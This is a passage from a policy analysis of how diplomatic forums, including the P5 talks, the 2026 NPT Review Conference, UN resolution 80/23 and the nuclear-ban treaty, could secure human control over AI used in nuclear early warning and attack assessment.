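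After these deletions, a US-Chinese text would probably contain launch notices, a narrow rule against autonomous cyberattacks on warning networks and a general sentence about human control over attack assessment. That sentence would be the first Chinese commitment that mentions a step before the launch decision. Washington could publish its own, more detailed rule about sensor reports on the day of signature and invite Beijing to do the same once China's system is complete. The planned memorandum on military crisis communications could include the launch notices and the cyber rule. A US-Russian text could go further than the US-Chinese one on false alarms but not as far on confirmation.

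## The five nuclear-weapon states' talks, the NPT conferences and the UN

A two-party agreement would leave out Britain and France, which have already promised human control over actions "critical to informing" a nuclear decision, and India and Pakistan, whose missiles could reach each other within minutes. Larger forums include more of these governments. Since December 2025 the UN General Assembly, the NPT Review Conference and the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons have all taken up human control over nuclear forces. Neither the Assembly's resolution nor the human-control paragraph in the NPT drafts mentions early warning, but parts of both come closer to covering it than the Biden-Xi statement does.

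### The P5 process

The P5 process is a series of informal talks among officials from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom hosted the first full conference in London in 2009. According to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), the participants are sometimes undersecretaries or deputy ministers and sometimes technical experts, but never heads of state, and they meet infrequently. The process has no secretariat and no voting, so a joint text needs the agreement of all five.

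The chair of the five states' talks rotates. Russia took it in 2023 and China in August 2024, and France holds it now. On April 27, 2026, the French foreign minister listed the topics France would urge the five to discuss this year: reducing strategic risks, a moratorium on producing nuclear material for weapons, the test-ban treaty, and strategic stability. AI is not on the list, though the chair could raise it under strategic risks.

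In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department arms control official, said that a Chinese and Russian commitment to human control would be very welcome in the P5 context. By spring 2026 all five states had made some pledge of this kind, but in separate documents with different wording.

The latest round took place in New York in the week of October 5, 2026, beside the General Assembly's annual disarmament debate. Diplomats speaking anonymously to *Arms Control Today* described it as an effort to understand one another's nuclear doctrines and postures. By November, none of the governments had said publicly what their officials discussed or whether they had agreed on anything.

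Nuclear testing may well have taken up more of the week than AI. American officials had been accusing China of conducting a small nuclear explosion in June 2020, and France, Britain and the United States had proposed that the five discuss ways to monitor test sites. On October 8 an American assistant secretary of state repeated the accusation at a public event, and several diplomatic observers considered the presentation confrontational.

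The five-state format still partly suits a discussion of warning systems, because officials who meet in private can describe how their officers check an alarm without also telling Israel, North Korea or the press. The talks have produced little, however. The five have published a nuclear glossary, and in January 2022 their leaders jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Diplomats have put that sentence in every version of the 2026 NPT text that outsiders have described in detail. The five could make an equally short joint statement on attack assessment, for instance that each state will keep people responsible for judging whether it is under attack.

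China would probably ask for something in return. At the NPT conference it objected to a paragraph on bringing more states into arms control. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, its objection was partly that the American plan for five-way talks ignores China's preferences, which include a treaty against using nuclear weapons first. The United States and Russia opposed a paragraph calling for a no-first-use policy. A sentence on attack assessment would have a better chance if France could keep it separate from that dispute.

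### What the NPT drafts contained

The NPT's 191 parties meet every five years to review how well states are keeping it. The 2026 conference ran for four weeks in New York, ending on May 22. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft of the final document unusually early and then revised it four times.

| Draft | What people would control | What it contained on technology |
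|---|---|---|
| First draft, May 6 | "nuclear weapons at all times" | Measures against risks such as interference in command and control |
| First revision, May 13 | "decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | The same, now naming AI |
| Second revision, May 17 | "decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | Measures against the risks of AI, and a reference to its benefits |
| Third revision, May 21 | Nothing | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
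| Final draft, May 22 | Nothing | The same phrase |

The evidence for the first three rows varies in strength. The fullest source is *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an unofficial, unverified pair of side-by-side comparisons that an anonymous user posted online. Other accounts match parts of it. The UN's press service quotes the same phrase about command and control from the first draft, and the Arms Control Association quotes the reference to AI from the first revision. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an analysis of the third revision, quotes the same words on human control from the second revision. But the unofficial comparison is the only source for the change from "nuclear weapons" to "decisions to employ nuclear weapons", so a negotiator should check it against the official drafts before citing it.

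If the comparison is accurate, the conference moved away from early warning before anyone removed the paragraph. Control over "nuclear weapons" is vague, but a delegate could argue that it includes the systems that inform leaders' decisions to use them. Control over "decisions to employ" them is close to the Biden-Xi wording. The first revision borrowed "control and involvement" from the 2022 American, British and French working paper but left out the part about "informing". According to the same comparisons, the second revision also dropped the reference to command and control.

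The nuclear powers may not have caused the narrowing. Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many states supported the first draft's wording on human control, but that several wanted it to require human control over decisions on nuclear use. Those states were apparently trying to make the text firmer, and may have narrowed it by accident because a rule about the decision is easier to state clearly than one about everything that leads up to it. Anyone drafting a text on early warning should expect the same suggestion from friendly delegations, and should cover both the warning steps and the decision.

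A different paragraph, on reducing nuclear risks, had the most useful language for early warning. According to the comparisons, the first three drafts suggested that nuclear-weapon states adopt "procedures to increase the time available for decision-making", exchange data, notify one another, and keep their forces at the lowest feasible alert. More time would help an officer check a machine's judgment, even if the text didn't mention machines. The third revision weakened this paragraph too. Elbahtimy notes that the five were then asked only to "explore voluntary measures", with an added statement that no single set of measures would fit every state.

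### Who objected, and why the conference failed

Human control had broad support at first. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, lists the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries), Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of it. Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary. InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts.

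That is probably right about open opposition, but delegations negotiated the later drafts partly in closed sessions, and others could have let Russia object for them. Elbahtimy expected the deletion to please "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", without naming any. France, Britain and the United States had all voted against a UN resolution on the same subject five months earlier, so they may not have tried hard to keep the paragraph. Nobody has published evidence that they asked Viet to remove it.

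Sethi and Samudra go further and conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use "open as a bargaining chip". The deletion is weak evidence for this. Russia had just promised "decisive human involvement" in its own report to the conference, and the American and French reports contained pledges too. A simpler explanation is that these governments prefer wording they can choose and change on their own. Either way, a state that resists a general sentence on human control will resist a detailed upstream commitment even more.

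The conference failed over Iran, not over the human-control paragraph, which Viet had removed by May 21. The last draft included a sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Arms Control Today (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet decided not to put the text forward, and the conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

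Other disputes might have prevented agreement on the final text anyway. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), in its account of the last day, describes deletions of text on nuclear sharing, North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which left many of the treaty's usual supporters indifferent to the final text. The American delegate said Washington had been ready to accept the final draft. If Iran had accepted it too, the conference would have succeeded, but the parties would have agreed to nothing on AI beyond a mention of discussing emerging technologies.

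The rules of procedure allow a vote once delegations have exhausted every effort to agree, but no review conference has adopted its final document by vote. One determined state can therefore get a paragraph removed, particularly when the paragraph's supporters care more about disarmament or Iran. A detailed rule for attack assessment would be easy to trade away.

### Questions that other states could ask

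One proposal from the conference might help without any new text on AI. Under the third revision, each of the five nuclear-weapon states would have presented its national report in a session open to all parties, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected questions in advance. Switzerland could then have asked the United States what "informing" means in its report and whether it covers the attack assessment. Indonesia could have asked Russia whether "the field of nuclear weapons" includes its warning centers.

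The final draft weakened this as well. It limited the reporting duty to the next review cycle and dropped the words "interactive discussion". The sessions would have taken place in a "private plenary", which Elbahtimy thinks probably meant excluding civil society and international organizations. On the last afternoon, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected, so the conference did not adopt it.

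The five states could answer such questions voluntarily. The next preparatory meetings are in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, before the review conference in New York in 2031. The 2028 meeting matters more for early warning than the 2031 conference, because China may have finished much of its warning system by 2031.

### UN General Assembly resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. On December 1, 2025, it voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt the only UN resolution devoted to AI in nuclear command. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs.

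In the first, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish national policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this principle and affirming that such systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. It also urges them to voluntarily tell "relevant forums" how they carry out these policies, "without prejudice to national security". In the third, it stresses the need to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures, and in the fourth it puts the subject on the agenda of its next session.

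This covers earlier stages of nuclear decision-making than any of the NPT drafts. A state that accepted American usage would have to count the warning satellites, radars and processing centers as part of the system that people must control. Su and colleagues found that the equivalent term in China refers mainly to software and applications, so Beijing might read the same paragraph as a rule about software. The resolution does not define the term.

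The Assembly was also concerned that AI could distort the setting in which leaders make decisions and shorten the time for a response, and that "hallucinations" and misleading outputs could lead to accidental nuclear use. These concerns apply to early warning, where a false attack assessment would be one such output. But "control and oversight" is a loose requirement that assigns few specific duties. A government could claim to comply if a supervisor can switch off a program that reports attacks to the president, even if no officer checks the reports.

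"Operationalizing" is the strongest word in the text, because a state that followed the second paragraph faithfully would have to publish an explanation of how people will exercise control. None of the launch-decision pledges comes with one. But the paragraph addresses "nuclear-weapon States", which in UN usage normally means the five that the NPT recognizes, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could reply that it does not apply to them. A revised text should use "states possessing nuclear weapons".

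### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists only the opponents, so it does not show whether the other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, supported the text, abstained or missed the vote.

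Nor does the summary give reasons. Russia's argument at the NPT conference, that such language is unnecessary, would explain its vote. The British and French votes are harder to explain, because the resolution's preamble quotes their own 2022 promise with approval. (It omits the United States, although Washington was a co-author of that promise.)

One possible reason is that the Assembly's demand covers whole systems, whereas the 2022 promise lets the three governments judge which actions are critical. Another is that the text ties human control to disarmament, repeating the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in each of the first three operative paragraphs. France refused to accept even a mention of the ban treaty at the NPT conference, so it may dislike any text that treats nuclear weapons as temporary.

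Other votes that day suggest that Britain and France did not object to UN discussion of military AI in general. The Assembly approved a resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 to 5, and one on autonomous weapons by 164 to 6. Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea opposed both, but Britain and France opposed neither. A revised nuclear text might therefore gain the support of Britain and France, and perhaps some of the 44 states that abstained, while the United States and Russia continued to vote no.

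Sponsors would have to decide how much to give up for those votes. They could replace "control and oversight" with the British and French phrase "control and involvement for all actions critical to informing" a decision, and ask each government to list the actions it considers critical. That wording would be narrower but more useful for early warning, because the lists would show whether each government considers attack assessment critical. Dropping the references to eliminating nuclear weapons would be harder. Sethi and Samudra identify the resolution as Mexico's, and Mexico has long argued that reducing nuclear risks must not become a substitute for disarmament.

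The fourth paragraph put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026, so sponsors could introduce a new text without first having to argue that the subject belonged there. Because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, even a unanimous one would not bind the nuclear-armed states. The reporting request would matter more than the demand, since anyone can see whether a government has published a policy.

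### The nuclear-ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, forbids its members to possess nuclear weapons. Its first review conference ended in New York on December 4, 2026. According to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, the 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI and other new technologies entering nuclear command and control systems.

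Before the conference opened, speakers at a Nuclear Ban Forum warned that AI in defense systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Other specialists, including Vaddi, expect AI to save time, so a text that simply repeated the warning would not persuade the militaries buying the software. A text that required a minimum time for officers to check the software's output would meet both concerns.

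All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, although 46 other countries came as observers and 26 that have signed but not ratified the treaty also attended. The parties' rejection of deterrence makes the nine unlikely to attend soon. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a Jiji Press report, quotes the parties' declaration on "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". A government that relies on deterrence for its security would find it awkward to endorse a safety rule from the same document.

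The parties promised dialogue with states outside the treaty, and campaigners say they have already had some influence. Melissa Parke, of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pointed to a new British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French compensation law for test victims, both of which came shortly before or during the conference. The timing suggests that campaigners may have had some influence, but compensating people for past tests is a much easier concession than changing how a warning center works.

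On early warning, the ban treaty's members can do more in other forums than through the treaty itself. They can sponsor and vote on General Assembly resolutions, and they can question the five nuclear-weapon states at NPT meetings, which those states attend.

### A standing expert group

Nobody is responsible for collecting and comparing what nuclear-armed states report about AI. The second paragraph of resolution 80/23 refers only to "relevant forums". A government could explain its policy at the NPT meetings, at the Conference on Disarmament or in a speech, and a rival would have to find the explanation and work out whether it answered the same questions as other states' explanations.

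A standing expert group could receive these reports on a common form. The Assembly could create it by majority vote, with perhaps 20 members who know either nuclear operations or the testing of machine-learning systems. It would need four answers from each state:

1. Which steps between the detection of a launch and a decision on nuclear use must a person carry out?
2. Does the officer who assesses an attack see sensor reports that have not passed through the software that combines them?
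3. Which kinds of test must a warning tool pass before it enters service?
4. What has changed since the last report?

A state could answer all four questions without revealing a threshold, a model or a review time. The group would publish the answers side by side and list any questions a state had left blank. It would not inspect anything, but its members could point out that an answer conflicted with a public contract or with last year's report, which a diplomat in a single embassy might not have time to notice.

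Technical groups of this kind have precedents. The Assembly has set up a Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the early NPT drafts mentioned favorably, and the seismologists who worked on the test-ban treaty are an older example. A group on AI in warning systems would depend mostly on what states chose to tell it, whereas the seismologists could learn a great deal from data that governments did not control, such as earthquake records.

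Getting states to participate is the larger difficulty. Six of the nine states that might report voted against the resolution that the group would grow out of. According to Elbahtimy, the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, including China, have also been reluctant to accept a milder arrangement that would only require them to answer questions about reports they already write. Russia sees risks in transparency and would probably not answer the second question. American officials could complain that the group would find far more to compare in American documents than in Chinese ones.

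The group could begin without them. It could fill in each form from public statements, send the draft to the government concerned and publish it with any corrections. The American form would include the 2026 national report, the Defense Innovation Unit's request for bids and the general's testimony that AI is "integral" to Strategic Command. U.S. officials might rather correct a misleading entry than let it stand. China might leave most of its form blank, but the blanks would be public, and its diplomats could expect questions about them at the 2028 NPT meeting.

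### Which forum could carry which text

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the UN's main negotiating body for disarmament, and all nine nuclear-armed states are members. It works by consensus. Talks there on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons have been stuck since the mid-1990s, so a treaty on warning software would probably take a very long time. The Conference is still a good place to make statements, as India did in February 2026.

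| Forum | Nuclear-armed states present | How it decides | Next date | Text it could carry on early warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 process | Five | All five agree | None announced | One joint sentence, or glossary entries |
| NPT meetings | Five | Consensus in practice | Vienna, 2028; review conference in New York, 2031 | Questions about national reports |
| General Assembly | All nine | Majority vote | Every fall | A request to publish which steps need a person |
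| Conference on Disarmament | All nine | Consensus | Every January | National statements; a treaty only in theory |
| Ban-treaty meetings | None | Agreement among the parties | Every two years, unless the parties decide otherwise | An appeal |
| Standing expert group | Those that choose to report | Set by the resolution that creates it | Does not exist yet | A common reporting form |

The forums where a text is easiest to adopt have the least power over the states that run warning centers. Mexico can get a detailed resolution through the General Assembly over American and Russian objections, but neither government has to follow it. A single sentence agreed in the P5 process would commit all five states, though any of them can block it by staying silent.

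The two could work together. A follow-up to resolution 80/23 might include a paragraph like this:

> *Invites* all states possessing nuclear weapons to list, in their published policies, the steps that a person must carry out before a decision on nuclear use, and to state whether these include judging whether an attack is under way.

A state could comply by adding two sentences to its next national report. The paragraph would be easier to accept than the existing demand because each government would choose its own answer and could say "no", though that would be embarrassing. Compliance would also be partly checkable, since anyone could see whether a state had published its list. If France, Britain and the United States all included attack assessment in their lists, France could take the lists to the P5 process and ask China and Russia to agree to a common sentence.

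Even this modest sequence depends on at least one nuclear-armed state going first, and Britain is a plausible candidate. Its Defence AI Strategy already encourages other nuclear powers to make commitments like its own. Its attack assessments would also matter less than American or Russian ones in a race to launch, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines, one of which is always on patrol. Britain could therefore publish a list that included attack assessment with little military disadvantage, though it would have to explain why it had voted against the resolution that asked for such a list.
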